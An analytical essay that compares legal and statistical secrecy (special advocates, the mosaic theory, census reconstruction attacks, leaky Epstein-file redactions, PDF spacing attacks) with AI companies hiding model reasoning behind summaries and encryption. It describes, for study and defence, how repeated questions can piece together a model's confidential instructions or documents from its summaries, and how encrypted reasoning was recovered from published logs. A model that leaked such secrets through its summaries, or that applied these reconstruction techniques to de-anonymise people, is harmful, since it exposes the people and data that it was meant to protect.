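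That restriction protects the secret, but it can make the advocate much less useful. Suppose the closed material places the shipowner at a meeting with arms dealers on 9 March. He has hospital records for that date but doesn't know they matter, because his advocate, who knows about the alleged meeting, can't ask him where he was that day.

A man known in court as AF was in this position. In 2008 the High Court found that the government had disclosed too little for him to mount any effective challenge, the New Law Journal reported. The government relied on an earlier judge's remarks to defend the hearing. The court replied that a hearing does not become fair just because the suspect's case seems to have no chance of success, according to the Inner Temple Library's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2008).

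The Court of Appeal reversed that decision later in 2008. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF AM and AN*, it asked whether the secrecy had caused "significant injustice" in the particular case. Under this test, a hearing could count as fair even if the suspect knew almost nothing of the case against him.

In June 2009, nine judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, adopted a firmer rule. According to the Inner Temple Library's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), they held that the suspect must know enough about the case against him to give effective instructions to his special advocate. A gist accusing the shipowner of "involvement in arms trafficking" would probably fail this test. If the gist accused him of meeting dealers on 9 March, he could produce his hospital records, and the government could still keep the clerk's identity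 secret.

The British rule, like section 6(c), judges a summary by what its recipient can do with it. In an American criminal trial, the jury and the defendant both see the substitute instead of the secret, but in a control order case, the judge uses the full secret evidence to decide while the suspect sees only the gist. People who use reasoning models are closer to AF's position, because the model produces its answer from the whole trace and they see only a summary of it.

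### Guessing at a defence

A judge who approves a summary has to predict how the defendant would have used the original. The judge in the arms case might regard the informant's job as trivial, not knowing that the owner had sacked a clerk in February. The owner would see its importance at once, but the government is withholding that detail from him.

American law reduces this problem by requiring defendants to describe the secrets they intend to use, which gives the judge something specific to assess. Defendants can also ask the judge to reconsider during the trial, when the defence has become clearer. These rules work reasonably well for someone like Fernandez, who knew the secrets from his job, but they are much less help to an outsider who doesn't know what the government has.

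The Fourth Circuit lowered the burden of proof for Moussaoui. Because he could not speak to the witnesses, he had to make only a "plausible showing" that their testimony would help him. His lawyers could not see the full reports, but they had the summaries and could choose passages from them, which spared the judge much of the guesswork. Britain gives the suspect's side a lawyer who can read everything, and since 2009 it has ensured that the suspect can tell that lawyer something useful beforehand.

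None of this helps if the information never entered the record. Judge Roger Gregory, who partly dissented in *Moussaoui*, pointed out that the reports included only what officials considered useful as foreign intelligence, so a witness might have cleared Moussaoui in a remark that nobody passed on. The majority accepted that this was possible but thought it unlikely, and noted that it had no evidence that it had happened. Gregory replied that he could not see how such evidence could ever emerge when everything was so secret.

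Judge Karen Williams thought the arrangement fair because Moussaoui could use every favourable statement while the government could not introduce incriminating ones. This advantage compensates him for the limits of the statements he had, but not for any that officials left out of the reports. Gregory's argument is stronger because Brinkema could check the summaries against the reports, but had no fuller record for checking the reports. Similarly, checking a reasoning summary against a model's trace can't show whether the trace is faithful.

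Gregory accepted that the trial would have to go ahead with written substitutes, but he would have ruled out the death penalty. He thought Moussaoui could not defend himself properly against a death sentence without asking the witnesses whether he had taken part in the attacks or known about them. Similarly, if a model's reasoning summaries don't give doctors enough to check a dose, a hospital could let them use the model to draft letters but not to set doses.

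## The mosaic effect: when harmless releases add up

A judge who approves a summary for the shipowner compares it with one secret memo, but readers can combine it with everything else they know. Suppose the summary attributes the report to someone with access to the port. A local newspaper has printed the port's staff list, and a customs file from an unrelated case shows that only one clerk worked on the days both shipments arrived. Together, the three documents identify Source K as the informant, even though none of them names him as one.

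Officials can check every release carefully and still give away a secret, because releases that are harmless separately can reveal it when combined. This is the mosaic effect, and lawyers call the argument based on it the mosaic theory. Officials can use that argument as an excuse to withhold almost anything.

Simple arithmetic can produce the effect. An office announces that its ten employees earn 52,000 on average. One of them leaves, and the office announces that the other nine earn 50,000 on average. Neither average reveals anyone's pay on its own, but together they show that the person who left earned 70,000, because the ten salaries add up to 520,000 and the nine to 450,000. If the office had rounded both averages to the nearest thousand, a reader could conclude only that the salary was between 60,500 and 79,500.

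### A lawyer's bill

In 1976 Morton Halperin, a former National Security Council official, asked the CIA for its outside lawyers' bills and fee agreements. The agency released papers about unclassified work but withheld the names and fees of lawyers who had helped with covert activities, such as changing defectors' names or buying property.

The CIA's reason for hiding the names was straightforward: a hostile intelligence service could watch a lawyer and see whom he met. To justify hiding the fees, the agency argued that a trained analyst could work out the size and nature of an operation from the size of the legal bill. In *Halperin v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1980), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found the argument about fees less convincing than the one about names. It still accepted it, reasoning that a piece of intelligence, "much like a piece of jigsaw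 puzzle", may help someone fit other pieces together.

Halperin objected that this was pure speculation. The court replied that any prediction of harm is partly speculative, and that Congress wanted to protect sources before anyone exposed them. A CIA official had testified that a competent hostile service would exploit a leak without drawing attention to itself. That is probably true, but it means a lack of known harm can never count against the agency.

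The U.S. Supreme Court endorsed the theory in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The requesters wanted to know who had worked on MKULTRA, a CIA programme of research into brainwashing and drugs. The Court let the agency withhold the names of the researchers and their institutions, because a knowledgeable observer could often identify a researcher from the institution. It held that the agency could withhold "superficially innocuous information" if it might help someone identify a source. The Court gave the example of an obscure Eastern European technical journal that anyone could subscribe to, but that might stop being useful if foreign governments learned the CIA subscribed to it.

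The Court thought judges should defer to the CIA's director because he knew "the whole picture" and they did not. It added that even explaining why something must stay secret could help a foreign intelligence service. A detailed Vaughn index can create the same problem.

### After 2001

Agencies used the mosaic argument more aggressively after 11 September 2001. David Pozen, then a law student, told WNYC Studios in 2005 that he thought the worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings to the press and public. The court upheld the closure without considering what any particular hearing might reveal, even though it said it could not see the mosaic itself.

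Pozen knew of only one freedom of information case in which the mosaic argument had failed. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter asked for the total number of times the FBI had used warrants that let it delay telling the target about a search. The government replied that adversaries could study the pattern and adapt. The court made its own assessment, found the claim too weak and ordered the release.

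The FBI later applied the mosaic argument to its own paperwork. It had a blanket policy of withholding search slips, on which its staff record their searches for requested files. A U.S. District Court rejected the policy as inconsistent with the Freedom of Information Act, and the FBI returned with a "targeted" version. In 2017, Lawfare reported, Judge Randolph Moss allowed the bureau to withhold slips case by case if a skilled requester could use them to piece together protected information.

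In *Osen LLC v. United States Central Command* (2020), a law firm representing American service members wounded in Iraq and the families of those killed sought photographs of armoured vehicles damaged by a type of bomb that the firm linked to Iran. A general stated that every photograph revealed a weakness, and that more than 500 pages of them would let an adversary compare weaknesses across many attacks. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, let the military withhold all the photographs.

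The court added that the general's argument would weaken as the military released more photographs one by one. This makes sense, because an agency can't protect information that adversaries have already pieced together. But it also gives agencies a reason to refuse the first harmless request.

### When reviewers disagree

The *Osen* case also shows how inconsistent reviewers can be. An Army command had given the law firm photographs of one attack, with its date and location, while Central Command refused to release similar ones. A lower court took the Army's release as a sign that such photographs were harmless. The Second Circuit disagreed because photographs of one attack contain no information about another.

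Disagreement does more damage when two reviewers censor copies of the same document. Suppose two people request the port memo from different offices. One reviewer blacks out the clerk's job but leaves the shipments and the warning about his record. The other blacks out the shipments but leaves "a clerk at the port" because it seems too vague to matter. Anyone who puts the two copies side by side can read everything except the code name.

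Neither reviewer has been careless. Each had to predict harm, and reasonable people can predict differently, particularly when their classification guides leave a lot to individual judgment. To avoid the problem, a reviewer has to check what other offices have already released and treat it as part of the new release.

### A claim that is hard to refute

Pozen accepted that harmless facts can add up. His Yale Law Journal abstract, which also appears in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, calls the theory "essentially valid". In the month of his interview, American intelligence officials opened a centre to gather public information in this way, from sources that included slogans on T-shirts.

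He complained that nobody could test the theory in a particular case. An agency claims that some unknown adversary might combine a record with some other unknown fact, and the requester can't prove that no such adversary or fact exists. Agencies may therefore turn to the argument when their other reasons are weak. The argument also has no obvious limit, because almost any fact might matter in combination with another. Jaffer (2010) similarly argues in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a description of the world but controversial as a justification for secrecy.

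The mosaic theory can also work against the government. Just Security notes that Justices Alito and Sotomayor have supported a version of it for judging surveillance, under which courts consider how long the monitoring lasted and how much it collected. Months of someone's movements can reveal a great deal about their life, just as a legal bill can reveal a covert operation.

The government answers, as it does in other secrecy cases, that its officials can predict harm better than judges. In mosaic cases, it says this is because officials know what the other pieces of information are. Pozen agreed that courts should defer to this expertise, but thought they should still ask whether a threat was realistic, as the court did in *Gerstein*.

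Agencies could also test their predictions by giving analysts a record before its release, along with everything already public, and seeing what they could discover. The FBI ran some kind of similar test, called Operation Mosaic. In 1982, FBI Director William Webster described how requesters could combine records released at different times, or add their own knowledge, to uncover sources and investigations. In *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit told the FBI to explain better why three files containing the phrase "Operation Mosaic" were not relevant to a request about the test.

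Such a test used to take analysts a lot of time. A language model can now read thousands of released pages and look for matching details, which makes it easier for agencies to run the test but also for anyone else to carry out the attack.

AI companies also rely on a mosaic argument when they hide reasoning traces to prevent distillation. A single trace would teach a rival's model very little, but a large collection might teach it a lot. This claim is much easier to test than the CIA's. A company could train a small model on a hundred, a thousand and then ten thousand of its own traces, and report how much the model improved each time. It could repeat the experiment with summaries to measure how much protection they add.

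### Rebuilding records from census tables

The US Census Bureau has attacked its own 2010 census in this way and published the results. The law requires the bureau to keep individual answers confidential, so it swapped some households between areas, produced its tables from the altered file, and kept that file secret. The individual records it released covered only a 10% sample and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. But it also published tables for individual census blocks, some of which had only one resident.

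Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, investigated whether outsiders could reconstruct individual records from the tables. No single table fully describes the only resident of one block in Yankton, South Dakota, but outsiders could reconstruct his record by hand from three. One table shows that the block has a single resident, who is White. Another shows that the block's only White resident is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic.

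For larger blocks, a computer searches for a list of residents that fits all the published totals. In one block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one list fits. It contains one White man aged 67 to 69, so anyone who knows his name, address and age can learn how the census recorded his race and ethnicity.

The researchers used 34 of the 180 sets of tables. These contained about 5 billion independent figures, roughly 16 for each of the 308.7 million people in the census, and the researchers wanted only five facts about each person. When ages were grouped into bands, exactly one list of residents fitted the tables in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Without two of the tables on race, this was true for only 83 million people, so those two ordinary tables had exposed 14 million more records.

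### What the census attack proves

These records have no names, and some describe households that the bureau had swapped. So the researchers matched them to lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates to see whether they could learn people's race and ethnicity. With lists that were on sale around 2010, they were correct for 41% of the people they matched. Guessing the most common answer in each block would have been correct for 46%. Critics had already raised this objection, and Abowd and colleagues accepted it for the population as a whole.

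Their reply depends on what counts as a leak. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents described themselves as White in the 2020 census, so it is easy to guess any resident's race. The guess would be just as good if that resident had never answered the census. The researchers count the census as breaching a resident's confidentiality only if it lets someone learn something they couldn't have learned without that resident's answers.

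They therefore looked at people who differed from most of their neighbours in race or ethnicity, were the only person of their sex and age band in the block, and lived in a block with only one possible reconstruction. The table compares ways of inferring these people's race and ethnicity. The last three rows show how well the attack would have worked if the bureau had protected the 2010 data differently.

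| Method | People attempted | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the 2010 tables | 2.42 million | 2.30 million | 95.2% |
| Guessing the block's most common answer | 2.42 million | 61,000 | 2.5% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's answers | 2.42 million | 488,000 | 20.2% |
| Reconstruction after swapping 5% of households | 3.19 million | 3.11 million | 97.4% |
| Reconstruction after swapping 50% of households | 2.01 million | 1.57 million | 77.9% |
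| Reconstruction after adding noise, as in the 2020 census | 671,000 | 147,000 | 21.8% |

These figures apply to a very well-informed attacker, because the researchers took the identities, addresses and ages from the census itself. With the lists on sale around 2010, an attacker could have made guesses about only 587,000 of these people, but 95% of those guesses would still have been right.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, challenged an earlier claim that the bureau could reidentify 179 million people. He argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each attaches different identities to the records. Whether he is right depends partly on how precise the ages need to be. The reconstructed records matched the real answers 92% of the time with ages in bands, but only 47% of the time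 with exact ages. His objection doesn't apply to the 97 million people in blocks where the later calculation gave a single solution, as long as age bands are precise enough.

*Escalation of Commitment* (2024) also criticises the bureau's work and finds a logical fallacy in how it confirmed its identifications, but it shows that simple arithmetic on a few tables is enough to reconstruct most blocks. The bureau did check its matches against confidential answers that a real attacker wouldn't have. Abowd and colleagues reply that an attacker could check a small sample or use the accuracy figures that the bureau has now published. The bureau's warning about the leak therefore gives attackers more information to combine with the tables.

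The attack proves that the tables revealed records the bureau's own rules should have kept secret. It was a simulation, however, and doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

### How errors and losses add up

In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim predicted an attack that Abowd and colleagues say their study is the first by a national statistical agency to show working on a large scale. Dinur and Nissim considered a database of n people, each with a secret value of 0 or 1, such as whether they have a disease. An attacker can ask how many people in any group have the disease. To protect each person's secret, the database gives answers that may be wrong by up to E people.

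Suppose the attacker asks how many people are sick in every possible group, then chooses any list of sick and healthy people that fits all the answers to within E. The list may mark some sick people as healthy. If there are k of them, the true count for the group containing only those people is k, but the attacker's list gives 0. Both numbers are within E of the same answer, so k can be at most 2E. The same reasoning applies to healthy people marked as sick, so the list is wrong about at most 4E people. In a database of 1,000 people with errors of up to 10, the attacker would get at least 960 right.

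Nobody could ask about every group, because 1,000 people form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that a computer can recover nearly all of n people's values from answers about a manageable number of random groups, roughly n(log n)², if the errors are much smaller than √n, which is about 32 for 1,000 people. A database that answers that many questions must therefore make its answers much less accurate or reveal nearly all the values.

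Differential privacy, which the Census Bureau adopted for 2020, quantifies this trade-off. A method has a privacy loss of ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. An agency can publish a count with a privacy loss of 0.1 by adding random noise that averages about 10 people up or down. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the release can raise a reader's odds that a given person is in the data by at most about 10.5%, whatever else the reader knows.

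If the agency makes several releases with independent noise, the likelihood ratios multiply, so the losses add up. For fifty releases at 0.1 each:

(e^0.1)^50 = e^5 ≈ 148

A reader who started with a 1 in 1,000 suspicion that someone was in the data could end up about 13% sure. This is the worst case, and finer calculations can give a lower total privacy loss, but the total still grows with each release, partly because a reader can average out the noise. If the agency published the same count fifty times with fresh noise, averaging the results would reduce the noise about sevenfold. An agency can set a limit on the total loss and stop publishing once it reaches that limit.

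The 2020 method reduces accuracy. When the researchers applied it to the 2010 data, the reconstructed records in blocks of fewer than ten people matched the real answers only 8% of the time, compared with 74% under the old method. In blocks of 1,000 or more, the figures were 76% and 92%.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, banned such noise from its statistics, saying it wants accurate and objective information. Under the order, which Desfontaines quotes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the bureau should preferably use coarser categories and may leave figures out only as a last resort. Coarser tables without noise are still exact, so readers can subtract one from another, and the bureau may have to publish fewer of them. Wang (2026), in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, reported that the public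 might lose data used for drawing electoral districts. Census officials have since conceded that the ban will prevent the bureau from publishing some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

### Why summaries have no privacy budget

No comparable method exists yet for adding up what written summaries of a secret file reveal. In a table of counts, one person can change each figure by at most one, so the agency can work out how much noise to add. Changing a single fact in the port memo might change every sentence of its summary, and a reader might infer a secret from what the summary leaves out.

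It is also unclear what the method should protect. If it protected the whole memo, the summary would have to be almost equally likely whatever the memo contained, which would make it useless. If it protected individual facts, officials would need a complete list of the sensitive ones, including those that matter only in combination, and they don't have one.

Random noise is also less useful in prose. A reader who knows the margin of error can still use a count of 47 instead of 52, but a summary that randomly changes two arms shipments to three, or drops the warning about the clerk's record, is false. Differential privacy can protect people whose data a company uses to train a model, but that protection doesn't limit what a summary reveals about a particular trace.

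Repeated questions to a reasoning model create much the same problem as repeated releases. Suppose an agency gives a model the port memo and tells it not to identify Source K. A user then asks fifty questions about the shipments. The user learns from one reasoning summary that the informant handles customs forms, from another that he works nights, and from a third that he joined the port last year. A filter that checks each summary separately might pass all of them.

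The comparison isn't exact, because an agency releases parts of a fixed file, while the model writes a new trace for each question. Fifty summaries of fifty traces can still reveal what the traces have in common, such as a confidential document, hidden instructions or the model's usual way of solving a type of problem. They won't necessarily reveal the full text of any one trace, but they may help an outsider rebuild the model's reasoning.

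To track what a user could piece together from separate summaries, a company would have to link that user's questions across conversations and any other accounts they have. It would then be collecting more information about its customers to protect its own secrets, and those records, when combined, could also reveal more than each does alone.

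## The Epstein files and other redactions that failed

Officials can choose the right words to hide and still reveal them. Suppose an agency releases a later report from the port with a black bar over the clerk's real name. The bar can fail in three ways.

- The name is still in the file. Someone drew the bar on top of the text, and a reader can copy the words underneath.
- The shape of the gap gives the name away. Only one name on the port's staff list is exactly as wide as the bar.
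- Another part of the release gives the name away. A second copy of the report shows it, or an index narrows it down.

The U.S. Justice Department released millions of pages about Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and sex offender who died in jail in 2019. Some files still contained the text under the redaction bars, and some copies of documents showed names that other copies hid. Many victims' names had no bar over them. The department also withheld material by mistake.

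### Thirty days

Congress passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act almost unanimously, and President Trump signed it on 19 November 2025. The Act gave the Attorney General 30 days to publish the Justice Department's unclassified records on Epstein and his associate Ghislaine Maxwell (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2026). The department could redact on five grounds, including victims' privacy and active investigations, but not to spare anyone embarrassment. It had to publish a written justification for its redactions and an unclassified summary of any classified information it withheld.

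The department first assigned 187 lawyers to the review and another 25 to check their work, according to a letter to Congress reproduced in emptywheel's *The Most Complex Friday Night News Dump Ever* (2025). It posted the first files on the deadline, 19 December, and more over the next four days, all without a log of what it had withheld.

Readers soon found that they could copy the text under some of the black boxes and paste it into a word processor. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* confirmed this. One affected document was an exhibit from the U.S. Virgin Islands' civil case against the executors of Epstein's estate.

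The Justice Department replied that parties to earlier litigation had applied those redactions. This is consistent with its letter to Congress of 30 January, *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), which says the department left third parties' existing redactions in place when it released documents. But the department still chose to publish the files, and its staff could have found the problem with the same copy-and-paste test.

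Lawyers had made the same mistake in January 2019, when the defence team of Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a court document with blacked-out passages that anyone could copy. Reporters learned that prosecutors believed Manafort had shared polling data with an associate they linked to Russian intelligence. His own lawyers had good reason to keep that secret, so a lack of motive doesn't explain the failure. AI companies that send customers an encrypted copy of the hidden reasoning also leave the text in the file, but they rely on a key instead of a black box to protect it.

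### The January release

By the end of December, the review had grown to 5.2 million files and more than 400 lawyers, according to Fortune's *DOJ Epstein review swells to 5.2 million files* (2025). On 30 January, the department released over 3 million more pages, with about 2,000 videos and 180,000 images, and said it had met its obligation to produce the files.

Within days, lawyers for the victims told a New York judge that the department had failed thousands of times to remove names and other identifying information. The department withdrew several thousand documents and blamed "technical or human error" (Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo, 2026, *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files*). In some files, double-clicking on a redaction revealed the text. In others, the reviewer had crossed out a name so thinly that it was still legible, and some nude photographs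 showed faces.

A Wall Street Journal review, republished in To Vima's *Epstein files release exposes names of at least 43 victims*, described two lists of victims. Redactors had hidden ten names but left one exposed in one list, and had hidden only one name in the other.

The same release also hid harmless words. The Independent's *Epstein files reveal sensitive private information despite redaction efforts* describes a caption for a nativity scene showing Jesus, Mary and a redacted third person. Someone had also apparently blacked out a dog's name in an email about walking and bathing it.

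Officials gave very different error rates. Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, put the problem at 0.001% of the material. A department spokesperson quoted in OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026) put it at 0.1% of released pages. For 3.5 million pages, those rates would mean 35 pages or 3,500. Even the higher figure covered only the errors that people had found by then, and strangers can identify a victim if her name appears on a single page.

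Journalists also noticed that the release included a summary of only one of the FBI's four interviews with one woman. In March the department published more of these records, which contained uncorroborated accusations against Trump, who denies wrongdoing. It said reviewers had "incorrectly coded" the files as duplicates, according to Durkin Richer (2026), in *Justice Department publishes missing Epstein files involving uncorroborated claim about Trump*.

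### The fight over what is still hidden

Katie Phang, a lawyer and journalist, sued the department in April 2026. In June, Judge Emmet Sullivan granted her a preliminary injunction covering disputed redactions, foreign-language files and the missing redaction log. A department spokesperson objected that Sullivan was asking the department to expose victims who later became co-conspirators (Axios, *Judge orders DOJ to release more Epstein files*, 2026).

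That objection could well be right for some of the names, but nobody outside the department can tell whether a black bar covers a victim or an accomplice. Sullivan therefore ordered the department to give him ten unredacted documents to read in private. Ms. Magazine's *Todd Blanche Confirmed as Attorney General* (2026) reports that the department then admitted it had wrongly hidden one of Epstein's own email addresses, but defended nearly all its other redactions. Its instructions had told reviewers to leave his email addresses visible.

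A proper log might have exposed such mistakes earlier. In February the department sent Congress a report that covered its redactions in four paragraphs. According to *Justice Department Appeals Order to Release Epstein FBI Interview Notes* (Jana, 2026), the department did not publish the report in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, until August. Unlike a Vaughn index, four paragraphs about millions of pages do not identify specific passages for a requester to dispute.

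The department released no foreign-language files, because the first reviewers could not tell whether the law covered them. Sullivan rejected that explanation in September, and on 28 October an appeals court refused to pause his order that the department start reviewing the files, according to The Dispute Index's *Phang v. Blanche* (2026). The department maintains that the law doesn't require this review and that Phang has no right to sue.

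The department has also refused to publish three sets of handwritten notes from FBI interviews, arguing that they duplicate the typed reports it has already released. Phang found nearly 100 examples of similar notes in the department's own online library. Sullivan ordered the department to publish the three sets on 9 November, and it appealed eight days later.

An agent writes a typed report from the notes, and may shorten or leave out what the witness said. As Jana points out, readers cannot know whether that happened without seeing both. The department called the notes duplicates, which assumed that the report summarized them faithfully, but a reader might want to check that.

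Blanche has long maintained that the files contain no classified information, which would mean the department owed the public no summaries of classified material. CBS News' *Classified material missing from Epstein files, documents suggest*, published in October 2026, reports that missing pages and a reference to classified documents contradict the department's claims.

### What the gap gives away

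A redaction can leak information even after someone has properly deleted the text. In most fonts an "m" is wider than an "i", so the exact width of a gap rules out most of the words that might have filled it. Some words still can't be told apart because they have the same width, as "martian", "templar" and "mineral" do in Times New Roman.

Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, found a further clue in PDF files made with Microsoft Word. Word's internal letter widths differ slightly from those in the PDF's font. Word adds up these differences along each line and shifts a letter whenever the total becomes large enough.

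If a secret name is still in a document when someone saves it as a PDF, the letters after the name are shifted by small amounts that depend on it. A redaction tool may then delete the name but leave those shifts in place. In 12-point type they come in units of 1/6,000 of an inch, which is too small for a reader to see, but software can read them from the file.

An attacker starts with a list of possible names, works out how each would have affected the line, and discards those that don't match. The researchers' software tested about 80,000 candidates a second on a laptop. The method can't find a name that isn't on the list, so it works best when the attacker already has a good idea of who might be involved.

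The researchers simulated redactions of American surnames in 10-point type. The table shows how often an attacker would be right if they chose the most common surname that fits the gap.

| How someone made the PDF | Times New Roman | Arial | Calibri |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spacing adjustments, as in Google Docs | 28% | 28% | 66% |
| Word 2007–2016 | 59% | 58% | 81% |
| Word 2019–2021 | 53% | 51% | 79% |

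The leak can also be measured in bits, each of which halves the number of candidates. A typical Word file leaks about 13 bits of information on a redacted surname, enough to pick out one employee in a company of 8,000 (2¹³ is 8,192). In a typewriter-style font, where every letter has the same width, the gap reveals only the number of letters, which is about 3 bits.

Copying still seems to be the more common danger. Bland and colleagues tested 11 redaction tools and found that two left the full text in the file. In public documents, mainly from courts and government agencies, they found more than 6,000 redactions whose hidden text anyone could copy and just over 300 that were vulnerable to their spacing attack.

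Turning the page into an image makes the attack harder but preserves the approximate width of the gap. An agency can protect the text better by rounding up the size of gaps or blacking out neighbouring words, but both make the release less informative. American agencies have to show how much they removed. A bar exactly as long as the missing text shows this most precisely, but it also reveals the most about that text.

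The number of hidden reasoning tokens on an AI customer's bill also shows how much text was withheld, but when a trace is thousands of tokens long, its length reveals almost nothing about the words in it.

### An index to the missing names

In October 2020 a federal court unsealed Maxwell's 2016 testimony in a civil suit, with many names blacked out. The transcript ended with an index, which court reporters often add, listing words alphabetically with the page and line of each appearance. The names were blacked out there too, but their alphabetical positions and page references were still visible.

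Reporters at Slate used the index to Maxwell's transcript to work out several of the redacted names, even though black bars hid every letter of them. Wider bars would not have helped, because the index was in alphabetical order. Suppose it has a blacked-out entry between "market" and "marriage" that points to a black bar on page 40. The name could be Marlowe but not Martin. If the entry lists thirty other places, the same name is missing from all of them, and the readable text around each one may contain another clue.

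Names leaked more obviously in the Epstein files. DW's *Epstein files* (2026) describes a transcript of a survivor's testimony in which reviewers had hidden her name on every page but the last, where a lawyer thanked her by name. The release also contained two copies of a call to a tip line, one with the caller's phone number bleeped out and the other with the caller's full name and contact details.

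Correcting a redaction can also make a secret easier to find. DW compared an early archive of the January release with the files online in mid-February, using hashes, which are short codes that change if a file changes. More than 500,000 files were gone. The department had announced only several thousand withdrawals, so the count probably includes files removed for other reasons. Other files had the same names but different sizes, and some of these had new redactions. Those redactions protect people from new readers, but anyone who saved the original can compare the two versions and see exactly which words the department decided to hide.

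### Tools, haste and rules

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026), dated 4 January, explains much of what went wrong. Reviewers had a confidential list of victims' names, and their software highlighted those names in each document. The highlighting could miss misspelled names and did not work on images or Excel files. It could also mark people who were not on the list.

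A sworn declaration has since identified the software as Everlaw, which let reviewers apply redactions in batches, according to Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026). A batch command can hide the same harmless word in many files at once, which may be why Joseph's name was redacted from the nativity scene. Everlaw also offers generative AI features, but it is unclear whether reviewers used them.

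Haste and scale made these weaknesses worse. The department identified more than 6 million pages, or roughly 12,000 for each of about 500 first-level reviewers. Many of the reviewers had left criminal cases to help. A second group of 40 lawyers checked samples, but sampling finds common mistakes more reliably than rare ones. If one page in 1,000 exposes a victim, a random sample of 100 pages has about a 90% chance of containing no such page (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905).

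The victims' lawyers rejected the volume of files as an excuse because the department already knew which names to remove. They were right about names in readable text, since a computer can search millions of pages for them. The department did run such searches on some of the material, including files covered by a New York court order. A name search wouldn't have caught a face in a photograph or a job that identifies someone, so a person needs enough time to look for those.

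The review rules were also flawed, and more time would not have fixed them. Under the protocol, reviewers had to assess each document on its own, "irrespective of its relationship to other documents", and even an email and its attachment counted separately. This makes the work easy to divide among hundreds of people, but it leaves nobody responsible for noticing when text redacted in one copy is visible in another. Reviewers also moved straight to the next file after marking one as a duplicate, so one wrong tag could keep a unique record out of the release.

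The rules also changed during the review. Victims' lawyers supplied more names to hide, and the department decided that some people it had been protecting were not victims. It stopped redacting those people's names, but they could still be redacted in files reviewed earlier. The department conceded in its January letter that inconsistencies "will likely exist".

Some redactions that looked arbitrary followed the rules. The department had said reviewers were to redact only information about victims and their families, but the protocol also required them to hide the names of most government employees and the contact details of many other people. The department also redacted or withheld about 200,000 pages under legal privileges, such as the one for internal deliberation, which are not among the Act's five grounds.

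The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Compliance* is examining how staff chose, redacted and corrected the files. An audit of this kind has to count both the sensitive details that got out and the harmless ones that reviewers hid, because a release that hides too much can still be unsafe. Telling reviewers to black out every doubtful name would have hidden more harmless details about dogs and carpenters, but it would not have protected a victim whose name was in an image that the software couldn't read. Similarly, an AI company could tell its summariser to be cautious and get summaries that omit a warning about a drug dose but still include a patient's address.

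## Reasoning recovered or rebuilt from what AI companies released

AI companies encrypt the hidden reasoning they send to customers. In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues reported a flaw at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that had let outsiders read it, though their method no longer works. Encryption also doesn't prevent a rival from training a model to write plausible reasoning from the answer and the summary. If a rival can do that, it may not need the real reasoning.

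### Secrets in published logs

Developers sometimes publish the full log of a session with an AI model so that others can check the work or continue it. The log may include the model's encrypted reasoning, which looks like a long string of random characters. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these logs from GitHub and Hugging Face, two websites where developers share code and data, and recovered the text of 315,320 encrypted blocks.

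Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything private, but the average session had 47 blocks, and 4.9% of sessions exposed at least one sensitive item. Some logs came from tests that gave the model an invented person's details. In real users' sessions, the researchers counted 704 private items, including 62 API keys (codes that give a program access to an online service), 33 passwords and 36 postal addresses.

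Most of these items also appeared in the visible part of the log, but 64 appeared only in the reasoning. The model may have taken some of these from its memory of earlier conversations. In other cases, the user may have deleted a password from the visible text before publishing the log, without knowing that the encrypted part still contained it.

Asking the model to anonymise a log could make the problem worse, because the model would reread the conversation and list in its hidden reasoning the details it had to remove. One OpenAI model recalled the API keys it was supposed to delete before the user published some code. The Justice Department would have made a similar mistake if it had attached its confidential list of victims' names to the Epstein files.

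The counts are approximate because a language model did the labelling and the researchers had no original traces to compare with their recovered text. In a separate test on programming problems, the length of the recovered text closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the companies reported, which suggests little was missing. An error in the recovery could still produce a false secret that appears nowhere else in the log, so the figure of 64 is less certain than the other 640.

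The developers who published these logs could not check what the encrypted blocks contained, because the companies had designed the blocks to be unreadable to customers. Someone who redacts a document with black boxes can test them by trying to copy the text underneath. The encryption was meant to protect the companies' reasoning, but it also kept customers from seeing that the blocks contained their own passwords. Panfilov and colleagues now advise deleting every encrypted block before publishing a log if the model has seen anything private.

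The cryptographer Matthew Green had disclosed the underlying weakness in May, but he says the companies did not acknowledge that it affected security. They took the August findings more seriously. The fixes can't undo any earlier copying. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the security firm Xint had found another flaw in OpenAI's system.

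Encryption also can't stop the model itself from revealing its earlier reasoning. The model has to read that reasoning to use it, so keeping it secret depends on the model refusing to repeat it. A company could keep the traces on its own servers and give customers only a reference number, but it would have to pay to store them.

### The campaign that OpenAI linked to Moonshot

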